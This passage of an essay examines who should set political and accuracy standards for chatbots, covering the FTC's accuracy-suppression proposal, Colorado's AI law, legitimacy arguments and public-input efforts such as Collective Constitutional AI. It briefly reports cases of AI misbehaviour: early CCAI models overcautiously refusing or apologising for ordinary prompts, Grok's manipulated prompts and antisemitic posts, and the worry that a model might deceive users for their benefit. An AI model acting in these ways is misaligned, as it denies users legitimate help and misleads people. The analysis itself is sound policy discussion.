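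So the June 30 date was already outdated when Tech Times published it. "Repealed" and "revised" are both fair, since Colorado abolished one act and passed another on the same subject. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law shifts the focus from the technology to its outcomes. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26. Mills adds that enforcement is suspended after xAI sued in April over the earlier act.

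The FTC knew about the change. Its summary of the proposal, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act. But an argument about the pressure the 2024 act put on companies doesn't automatically apply to its replacement. The FTC would have to show what the new law and its rules lead companies to do.

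### Is there an undistorted model to compare with?

Anyone who accuses a company of suppressing accuracy needs some idea of what its model would otherwise have produced. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no "unaltered" baseline exists, because developers can't make a model answer questions without choosing which replies to reward. The law firm ZwillGen also lists the idea of a "natural or default state" among the FTC's misconceptions about AI.

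The FTC doesn't need an untouched model, however. ZwillGen quotes it as objecting to a company "intentionally" producing "a worse output in service of another objective", which requires only comparing two models the company could have built. Suppose a developer's model gives the correct police budget, and the developer retrains it to give a lower figure because the correct one might help campaigners for cuts. Human choices shaped both models, but only the earlier one gives the correct figure.

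The comparison fails when people disagree about which output is worse. Suppose the developer replaces an answer in favor of shifting the money with one that presents both sides. Some users will find the new answer more objective, while others will say it hides where the evidence points. Sayyed's similar examples are advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgment on a contested historical question. None of these has a single best output that an agency could discover. He would limit the policy to claims that anyone can verify, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named or obeyed a limit the company had announced. The FTC would lose little by accepting this, because its strongest cases involve such claims.

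### When correcting bias makes a model more accurate

The FTC treats state anti-discrimination rules as pressure to produce false results. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) calls this a false dichotomy, since a system that discriminates is often making mistakes. A LinkedIn program, for example, once recommended men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified, so employers who wanted the best candidates got worse recommendations. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) similarly told the FTC that responsible businesses correct such biases to make their products more accurate.

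The FTC could agree with all of this. A correction that improves accuracy doesn't steer the system away from what the user wanted, so the proposal gives no reason to object to it. The dispute is about corrections that lower accuracy, as some do. The hiring screen with two groups of 100 applicants picked 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and 72 of those 90 were suitable. Suppose the company had to pick 45 from each group, and chose at random whom to drop from A and whom to add from the 70 it had rejected in B. About 12 of the 15 people dropped would be suitable, but only about one of the 15 added would be. The number of suitable people picked would fall from 72 to about 61.

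A rule against discrimination can therefore raise accuracy in one system and lower it in another. The effect also depends on what the rule requires, since measures against algorithmic discrimination needn't include equal numbers, and on what the system is supposed to predict. A program might predict very accurately whom a company hired in the past and still be poor at finding people who would do the job well. The FTC would have to examine particular systems to know whether a law like Colorado's makes them less accurate, because its general argument can't establish this.

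The ACLU also argues that rejecting an applicant is conduct, not speech. When a state forbids a landlord's software to discriminate, it regulates what the landlord does, just as it would if he sorted the applications by hand. And reasonable consumers may well expect the tools they buy to obey the law. The FTC's best reply is that a vendor misleads an employer if it advertises the most accurate prediction available but sells one it has adjusted for another purpose, even an admirable one. Sayyed agrees that compliance with state law is no defense to deception. But this reply supports a case only against the advertisement, not against the state's law.

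### Obeying both laws

The FTC's claim to override state law depends on a conflict between state and federal law. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the agency's reasoning that a state law "that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" obviously conflicts with Section 5. Such a law would conflict, but the FTC also accepts that a company deceives nobody if it clearly discloses what its system aims at. As Sayyed points out, a company could adjust its model as Colorado requires, tell its customers, and comply with both laws.

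The FTC might answer that disclosure is hard in practice. A company that serves the whole country would have to keep telling users in Texas that Colorado's rules had affected their answers, and many companies would rather hide this. The burden is real, but the FTC can act against a company that hides the adjustment, and Sayyed seems right to argue that a burdensome disclosure isn't enough to create a conflict. He adds that courts decide such conflicts for themselves and give little weight to an agency's opinion in a nonbinding statement. An agency that wants a binding national rule has to go through a formal rulemaking, with hearings and a record of evidence that courts can review.

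### Can a government agency decide what is accurate?

The most basic objection is that the state shouldn't be the judge of truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. Few people would regard this as ordinary consumer protection. The groups also quote the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". That case concerned social media, and the Court hasn't decided how far the same protection covers the training of a language model.

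The libertarian Cato Institute shares this objection with groups that favor anti-discrimination law. It accuses the FTC of acting as an arbiter of truth, and compares the proposal with the agency's February 2026 warning that Apple News might be deceiving users through its choice of stories.

The FTC can reply that it regularly judges claims about products. It has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, and the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. It could also call the newspaper comparison misleading. Readers know that a newspaper has editors with opinions, but AI companies market their models as tools for finding answers, and a user may not know that anyone shaped what she reads. These arguments have some merit. If a company secretly trained its chatbot to understate the side effects of a drug made by one of its investors, nearly everyone would want the FTC to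 step in.

The draft doesn't apply this principle evenly. Sayyed observes that its examples of improper aims, including "equity" and "left-wing ideology", all come from one side of politics, while it exempts cybersecurity limits without analyzing whether consumers expect them. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. The FTC's best answer is that people expect refusals for safety but don't expect a political agenda. That may be true, but the FTC hasn't offered evidence that consumers believe this. Sayyed adds that the FTC relies on a single news story about an employee's remarks for its claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts.

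The three advocacy groups warn that a future Commission could use the same power against models whose treatment of climate science or vaccines it disliked. Supporters of the proposal won't always control the agency, so they have as much reason to worry about this as opponents do.

Whether the FTC has to decide what is true depends on the kind of case it brings. If a company promised to have no political bias and trained its model to favor one party, the FTC could prove the deception from the company's training instructions without deciding which party was right. If the FTC instead accused the company of distorting American history, it would first have to decide what an undistorted history includes.

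## Who has the right to set the standard

The right to set a chatbot's standard does not depend on how good the standard is. A hacker who breaks into a company's chatbot and rewrites its instructions on police funding has no right to make that change, even if the new answers have correct figures and people on both sides find them fair. But if a city holds a fair vote on how its own public-information chatbot should treat the subject, the residents have the right to set the rule, even if they choose a bad one that leaves out some of the best evidence.

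Legitimacy is the right to set and enforce a standard for others, which is separate from whether the standard is correct. Sociologists also use the word for people's acceptance of that right, with or without good reason. A company could have either kind without the other.

### Choosing principles when people disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that we can't avoid the question of who sets the standard by finding the correct moral principles and building them into AI. First, every leading moral theory either has implications that seem badly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who had found the truth couldn't count on convincing everyone else, because reasonable people hold different values. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel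 concludes that we should look for a fair way to choose principles, and he considers three.

One way to set the standard is to look for principles that people already accept, though for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since religious and secular traditions on several continents support them. But the rights that nearly everyone accepts, such as protection from violence, cover few cases. They would rule out a chatbot defending the torture of suspects, but they wouldn't settle how it should discuss the police budget. Rights to goods such as health care cover more cases but have less support.

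Another approach is Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a burglary victim or a young man whom the police often stop would probably want a chatbot to describe both risks. The weakness is that nobody has actually agreed to anything, and whoever works out what these imaginary people would choose will probably attribute many of his own opinions to them.

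The last method is to combine people's real views, for example by voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for doing this breaks some condition that seems reasonable. Suppose a third of residents rank a balanced answer first, a verdict second and a refusal last. Another third rank a verdict first, a refusal second and a balanced answer last. The rest rank a refusal first, a balanced answer second and a verdict last. Two-thirds of residents then prefer a balanced answer to a verdict, two-thirds prefer a verdict to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to a balanced answer. Whichever answer wins, a majority would have preferred another. Gabriel still sees an advantage in voting over the other two methods, because people who vote for a principle have endorsed it, which helps to make it binding on them.

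### Why acceptance isn't enough

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) is concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense, which depends on whether people accept an authority. Social media companies, he notes, made it much easier for people to publish and organise but still faced a revolt over who had let a handful of firms decide what everyone could see. He expects the same to happen with AI. People might refuse to accept a developer's authority even if its model were accurate and harmless.

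People cooperate more willingly with an authority they think is rightful, but their acceptance doesn't establish its right to set the standard. Abiri cites research in which the outward forms of law made Chinese respondents see policies, including censorship of online speech, as more legitimate, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. A censor with orderly procedures can therefore gain acceptance without deserving it. Similarly, if a developer surveyed its users and found that 80% were content with its political rules, the result would be useful but wouldn't show that the developer was entitled to make those rules.

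### Does a chatbot's standard need anyone's consent?

Most private rules don't need a vote. A vegan supermarket, for example, can refuse to sell meat without one. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what would make an AI model different. They think the main worry is coercion. If an AI assistant won't buy meat for its user, the people who set its rules may be restricting what she can do. Whether this is coercion depends on her alternatives. It isn't if she can easily use another assistant or shop for herself, but it might be if everyone has to shop through that one assistant.

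Someone who wants democratic control on these grounds has to show four things:

1. The people who set a model's rules can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Rule by experts could not prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with every step. A democratic process needs rules about who votes and how, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules. A second vote to settle them would need rules of its own. The affected people may also agree on so little that a model needs many further rules, which somebody else has to impose. Experts could prevent coercion too, by making sure that people always have several differently designed models to choose from. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against monopoly.

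Their argument works better for refusals than for slanted answers. A user knows when an assistant has refused to buy meat, and she can go elsewhere. If a chatbot leaves out the best argument for one side of the police debate, she may never find out, so she has no reason to leave. Coercion is too narrow a test for political answers because the developer can influence what she believes, and perhaps how she votes, without restricting her freedom to act. The result also affects her neighbours, including those who have never used a chatbot.

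### Developers

A developer's best argument for setting the standard is that it made the product. Newspapers choose their editorial line without asking the public, and a company that has to answer for its model's mistakes needs some control over how the model behaves. The developer also knows the system best, and dissatisfied customers can leave.

OpenAI and Anthropic use this freedom with some restraint. Both make balance the default on contested political topics and let users or businesses change that default. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be deciding what is moral for everyone. It concedes that even "helpful and safe" is a value-laden goal,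 and that a more intelligent model wouldn't remove the need to choose values.

Both companies can change these rules without anyone else's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* quotes Anthropic calling its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz complains that the company doesn't say who must approve changes, but he doesn't want the constitution to be hard to amend yet, since it is an early draft on very hard questions. That seems sensible, but the constitution could name the people who may amend it and still be easy to amend. Small changes of wording can matter to outsiders. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports one such deletion, after which an OpenAI spokesperson had to explain that the company still valued objectivity.

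The main objection to letting developers set the standard is that a few private companies would control much of what the public learns. A chatbot answers each person separately and on nearly every subject, so a slant is harder to notice than in a newspaper. Developers also have their own interests. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over AI policy and industry norms, and people ask Claude about both of these political subjects. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which of their objectives comes first when two conflict.

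A developer may also give in to pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets the training as an attempt to satisfy current political demands in the United States. The timing of the publicity fits that reading, but Anthropic says it began rewarding these traits in early 2024, a year before the administration took office. Outsiders can't tell whether the reading is right, which is part of the problem with leaving the choice to a company. The argument from editorial freedom is much weaker if the developer is trying to please the government.

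### Grok and its owner

xAI's Grok shows what can happen when a model's owner, in this case Elon Musk, takes a close interest in its politics. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten its review of changes.

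In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk publicly called the answer objectively false and said he was working on it. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised and said an update to code outside the language model had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

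xAI's explanation for the February and May changes was that nobody had authorised them. That is a fair complaint against an employee who acts alone, as it would be against the hacker. But if Musk had approved the instruction to protect his own reputation, the change would have been authorised, and users would have been no better off. A company's internal procedure determines who may act for the company. It can't show that the company has the right to hide criticism of its owner from the public.

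The argument about political violence was different because it was partly about facts. An owner may decide that his chatbot should be blunt, or even conservative if he says so openly. But owning it gives him no special authority on how many people political extremists have killed. If Grok's answer was wrong, showing that required better figures.

### Governments

Unlike developers, elected governments answer to voters, who chose them and can remove them. They also already make rules for powerful industries, and a city can regulate its taxis without understanding driving better than the drivers do. If millions of people rely on chatbots for political information, there is a democratic case for letting their elected representatives set the standard for correcting bias.

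A government that sets the standard could use it to control which viewpoints a model expresses. Elections give a government authority because voters can judge its record. If officials who cut the police budget could also decide how chatbots describe the cut, they would undermine the judgment their authority rests on. This worry explains much of the opposition to the federal rules on accuracy and neutrality. It is less serious for rules that don't depend on viewpoint, such as a requirement to publish a model's system prompt.

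American officials answer to American voters, but a model built in California may advise someone in Nairobi about the Kenyan police, and she can't vote in the United States. Each government could set the rules for its own territory, but Gabriel objects that holding power in a place doesn't give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Some governments require models to endorse official claims, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, note that developers there must either obey or leave. Abiri suggests that a public body could write base rules for a global model and local bodies could add to them. This would work fairly well for differences between Sweden and Kenya, but it wouldn't help a dissident whose local body wants the model to denounce her.

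### Taking the standard from law

A developer could train its model to follow existing law instead of having officials write rules for chatbots. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The model could obey the rules that would bind a human doing the same task, so that it wouldn't commit fraud when writing an advertisement. It could interpret its instructions the way courts interpret statutes. Or its designers could borrow legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

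The law is an attractive standard because people with a recognized right to make rules have already written it. In a working democracy, lawmakers debate in public, courts give reasons, and voters can have a bad law changed. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with specifications that companies write largely in private. They call the law a lower bound and don't claim that legal behavior is always good.

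The law sets a very low minimum for political answers. A columnist may lawfully argue for cutting the police budget or for doubling it, and may leave out the other side completely. A model that obeyed the same rules could do the same. In the United States, constitutional protection for speech might also prevent the government from requiring balance. So a developer can't determine what the default response should be from the content of the law.

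Legal methods may be more useful than legal rules. The AI judges that compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia disagreed partly because their instructions didn't specify which viewpoints are "significant". A developer that worked like a court would publish a decision on, for example, whether abolishing the police is a significant viewpoint, give its reasons, and follow that precedent in similar cases. People could then argue with the reasons. This would make the developer's judgments more consistent, but the developer would still be the one making them.

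Someone also has to choose which country's law applies. According to Kolt and colleagues, the choice could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects. Suppose an Australian asks for a limerick mocking the king of Thailand, which the model may write under Australian law but not under Thai law. A cautious developer might obey both laws, and its model would then refuse to criticize exactly those rulers who punish critics, which is the pattern the Oversight Board found.

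Laws can also be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed model clearly shouldn't obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights as one possible check. This is surely right, but it means that their proposal, which gets most of its legitimacy from lawmakers, also requires somebody other than the legislature to decide which laws a model may ignore. They acknowledge that a model choosing which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law.

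### Users

A user has the best claim to decide what a chatbot does for her alone. If she wants a speech against shifting police funding, she shouldn't have to convince the developer that her cause is good. OpenAI applies this idea outside politics too, and says its model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical defence.

One objection is that people reward flattery. Kazeev and Phan distinguish what people say they want from what they prefer in the moment. Most say they want an honest and accurate assistant, but they tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. A model that learns from these ratings will praise a user's opinion of the police and also praise her neighbour's opposite opinion. The other objection is that if each person's model confirms what she already thinks, people lose a common source of facts to argue from.

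Both objections apply mainly when the model guesses what the user would like. A person who asks for a one-sided speech knows that it is one-sided, but a person whose chatbot infers her politics from earlier conversations and adjusts its account of the evidence to match hasn't chosen that adjustment. Requiring explicit instructions therefore respects users' choices better than personalising everything for them, though it doesn't settle what the model should do for the many people who give no instruction.

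Her authority is also limited to her own affairs. She may choose a tone, a point of view or a length, but she can't authorise a false accusation against a police officer.

### Experts

Experts can know things that developers, officials and users don't. A criminologist can judge better than most people whether crisis teams reduce injuries. Some philosophers would extend this to morality and have people who study ethics choose a model's principles.

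Supporters of democracy sometimes use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that large groups judge better than experts. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right and votes independently, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters who get their news from the same places also don't judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts can also use the theorem, by voting among themselves. They also note that it assumes a correct answer exists, which many people who favour democratic control doubt.

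Expertise in ethics is harder to establish than expertise in crime. A criminologist's forecast can fail, but there is no agreed test that a moral philosopher's theory can fail, and philosophers disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does. One response is to take the disagreement into account. An expert could give each moral view a probability $p_i$, estimate how good an option would be if that view were true, $v_i$, and choose the option with the highest value of

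$$\sum_i p_i\, v_i.$$

Suppose an expert gives 70% weight to the view that a chatbot should offer a verdict when the evidence favours one side, and 30% to the view that doing so wrongs the people who disagree. If a verdict scores +1 on the first view and −4 on the second, its total is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. A balanced answer that scores 0 on both views is then the better choice. The method makes her reasoning clear, but another expert could replace −4 with −2 and reach the opposite result. Even if she chose her numbers thoughtfully, other people would still want to know why those numbers should bind them.

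### A floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan want certain principles to hold regardless of users' ratings or majority opinion. They argue that developers should make a model as competent as possible within the constraints that it be accurate, honest and lawful. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but it mustn't invent a customer's testimonial. Honesty is a constraint rather than one goal among others because a model trained only to get results might learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it.

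Above this floor they allow a lot of variety. A model should adapt to local customs, and it should present the range of reasonable views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. Police funding is another such question. The floor would require the model to give accurate figures and not invent statistics, and the model would describe the rest of the debate.

The proposal's best feature is its defence of accuracy. People on both sides of the police debate need the right figures, so they can all accept accuracy as part of the minimum standard, each for their own reasons. This is close to Gabriel's overlapping consensus, and it gives the factual part of the standard a good claim to legitimacy.

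However, the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want. They use it to reject widespread prejudices and harmful practices. One of their examples is the belief, held by about 30% of adults worldwide, that children need physical punishment. Such punishment is still lawful at home in more than 130 countries and territories, so a lawfulness requirement can't exclude it there. Accuracy requires a model to report the evidence that it harms children, but a parent could accept all of that evidence and still think discipline matters more. Rejecting that view requires a moral judgment about how to treat children, which isn't on their list.

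Gender roles raise the same difficulty. Kazeev and Phan test whether a value belongs on the floor by asking whether something outside people's preferences can settle it. They acknowledge that nothing of this kind settles questions about gender roles. By their test, a model should therefore treat traditional and equal roles as a legitimate difference of opinion, though they clearly don't want it to reproduce misogyny. Adding equal respect would improve the floor, but they would have to defend it as a moral commitment.

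They answer the complaint about democracy by saying that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. The city's vote on its chatbot did, but having good norms doesn't entitle anyone to impose them. They do suggest publishing the floor, giving reasons for each version and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Even so, they expect existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes to govern it, so the people who design the tests would have much of the power.

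### People harmed by errors

People whom a model harms have a special claim to set the standard, since they suffer from a choice somebody else made. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that AI systems should embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives they affect, sometimes powerfully. Those people may not be users. If a chatbot falsely says that a named officer was dismissed for assault, the officer suffers even if he has never used it. An applicant whom a hiring model rejects may not know that a model was involved.

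The officer is easy to identify as a victim because the error is factual. He can produce his employment record and demand a correction. The victims of a slanted political answer are much harder to identify. Suppose a chatbot's answers favour crisis teams, and the city moves some of its police budget to them. People who wait longer for an officer may say the bias harmed them, while people whom a crisis team treated gently will say there was no bias, or that it previously ran the other way. We can't find the victims first and then ask them to set the standard, because we need a standard to decide which group suffered from an error.

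Weighing these harms is difficult too. Suppose a strict refusal policy mildly inconveniences 10,000 people and saves five from serious harassment. The policy does more good than harm only if one case of harassment is more than 2,000 times as bad as one inconvenience. The five can describe what harassment is like better than anyone, and a developer that never hears from them will probably underestimate how bad it is. But they may overlook the inconvenience to others.

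This suggests that people who suffer harm have a strong right to a hearing and a remedy, but not to write the whole standard. Someone hit by a car, for example, should have a say in road safety but doesn't get to set every speed limit.

### What disclosure, appeal, exit and competition add

All of these claims would be stronger if other people could see, challenge or escape the decision. Disclosure comes first because challenging or escaping a decision depends on being able to see it. After xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, outsiders could read the instruction about politically incorrect claims and connect it with Grok's posts. But disclosure doesn't create a right to set the standard, and the hacker wouldn't gain one by publishing his instructions. Companies can also publish principles that have little effect on what their models do, and Abiri warns that people who notice this may trust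 the companies less than before. A useful disclosure would include the current rules, the reasons for them and a record of every change.

An appeal lets someone who didn't make the original decision review it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the most developed example, Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings serve as precedents. A similar body for chatbots could help the falsely accused officer. It would be less useful to a reader who never learns that an answer was slanted, so it should also accept complaints about patterns of slanted answers, supported by audits. More fundamentally, Abiri points out that a fair appeal can justify how a company applies its rules, but not why that company gets to make rules for so many people.

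Being able to switch chatbots is more valuable when switching is easy and people know what they are leaving. A user can switch in a minute, but a city employee may have to use the chatbot her employer bought. Being able to switch doesn't help residents who never use chatbots.

Competition lets users switch models, but switching helps them only if the models differ. In the Swedish election study, four of the six models tested wrote much alike, so a user who disliked one of the four would have gained little by switching to another of them. Steingrüber and Baum therefore worry about too much uniformity among models as well as monopoly. But competition between openly partisan models would bring back fragmentation. A regulator could reduce both risks by making it easy to switch and requiring each developer to publish its political defaults, without dictating what they should be.

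These safeguards limit whoever sets the standard, but they don't give the public a part in writing it. Abiri thinks models with a large effect on public debate need rules that a recognised public body adopts openly, with reasons, and revises at set times. Members of the public would help draft the rules, and the body would have to accept their proposals or explain why it hadn't, because he argues that consultation without that duty is only a formality.

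## Asking the public to set the standard

Since 2023, developers and researchers have tried several ways of letting the public help choose a model's rules or the preferences it learns from. Participants in these collective input processes say how a chatbot should behave when someone else asks about a topic such as the police budget, whereas respondents to an opinion survey give their own views on the topic.

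### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, carried out the first full case of asking the public to set the standard in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project from recruitment to finished model. The project builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot with an AI grader that judges responses by written principles. Anthropic's constitution was then a list of 58 principles that employees had compiled, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The organisers wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list.

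A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools couldn't match them by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants who hadn't done so had submitted a lot of off-topic text. The sample therefore represents Americans who follow AI news better than it represents the American public as a whole. Huang and colleagues assumed this screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but people can hear of ChatGPT without reading about it or discussing it.

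Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements and made people vote on about 30 before writing any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report crimes. It also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. That may be a bad idea, but it is a view about who should have access to AI, and the moderators, not the other participants, rejected it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, accepts that reasonable people can disagree with such decisions.

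Polis then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The organisers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement that 85% of each group supports scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. If everyone in one group supports a statement but only 40% of the other group does, it scores 0.40.

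The organisers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they thought the training was more likely to work on a document of similar length. The length of the company's list therefore determined how much support an idea from the public needed. The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

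### The two constitutions and the two models

Anthropic published the outcome in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) and compared it with its own constitution. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what a model should avoid.

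Some of the overlap comes from the organisers. One of Anthropic's examples of a shared principle, about respecting freedom, equality and protection from discrimination, was among the 21 starting statements, seven of which the organisers had based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants still had to approve it, but they didn't come up with it themselves. Huang and colleagues doubt that the starting statements made much difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them.

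The organisers left out statements that the two groups disagreed about, such as one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues conclude that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave, and that public participation might transcend partisan divides. I think the process makes agreement look easier than it is, because it drops the statements that divide people and many of those it keeps are vague. One principle, for example, is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Someone who wants to cut the police budget and someone who wants to raise it can both vote for that while expecting different answers from the chatbot. The vote shows that people want an unbiased model, but a developer can't learn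 from it which standard of bias to use.

The organisers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, especially disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, which implies that raters would prefer Anthropic's model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, whereas Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

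The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to give political opinions more often than the company's model did.

On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of American survey respondents, the public's model scored two to three percentage points lower than the company's with every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Oddly, the model trained on the public's rules was less like the public in its opinions, probably because those rules discouraged it from giving opinions. People who write the rules for a chatbot apparently don't ask it to think as they do, which is further evidence against matching public opinion as a standard.

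The comparison can't show that the public's model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. The organisers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

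The researchers also made decisions that participants didn't vote on. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for their earlier responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. That weight probably affected ordinary conversations more than most of the principles did.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

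OpenAI asked people to judge specific answers, which are less vague than principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 English-reading participants in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might disagree about the ideal response. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had run pilot studies of about the same size before it updated the Model Spec in February 2025.

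The company then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is encouraging for the Spec as a whole, but less so for its treatment of politics. The figure also depends on how the ranking model interprets the Spec, which is often open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched the participants' partly because of that training rather than the Spec's text.

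OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into amendments to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

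Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest because of principle or feasibility. They weighed the participants' preferences against other concerns, including whether more permissive rules could allow political manipulation on a large scale. That worry is sensible, since a person ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million prompts. But this process gives the company the final decision on the subject where it and the public disagreed most. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

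Other researchers collect preferences for any developer to use. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rate the replies. Participants also described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, so a developer can see which people liked which answers. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gathered almost 200,000 comparisons of responses from people in five countries. They had first surveyed 15,000 people and found that human preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. Raters can't express a preference for a different kind of answer if the models all produce similar ones, so the researchers generated more varied responses.

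These two datasets would let a developer include people missing from its usual pool of raters. But the developer would still have to choose whose ratings to use, and how to weight them, before the data could determine how a model talks about the police.

Anthropic has more recently consulted people in other ways. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform Claude's constitution. After one session about how mentors help people resist temptation, researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests. In December 2025, for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic could learn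 from both exercises, but in neither did it ask the public to choose a model's rules.

### How to combine the votes

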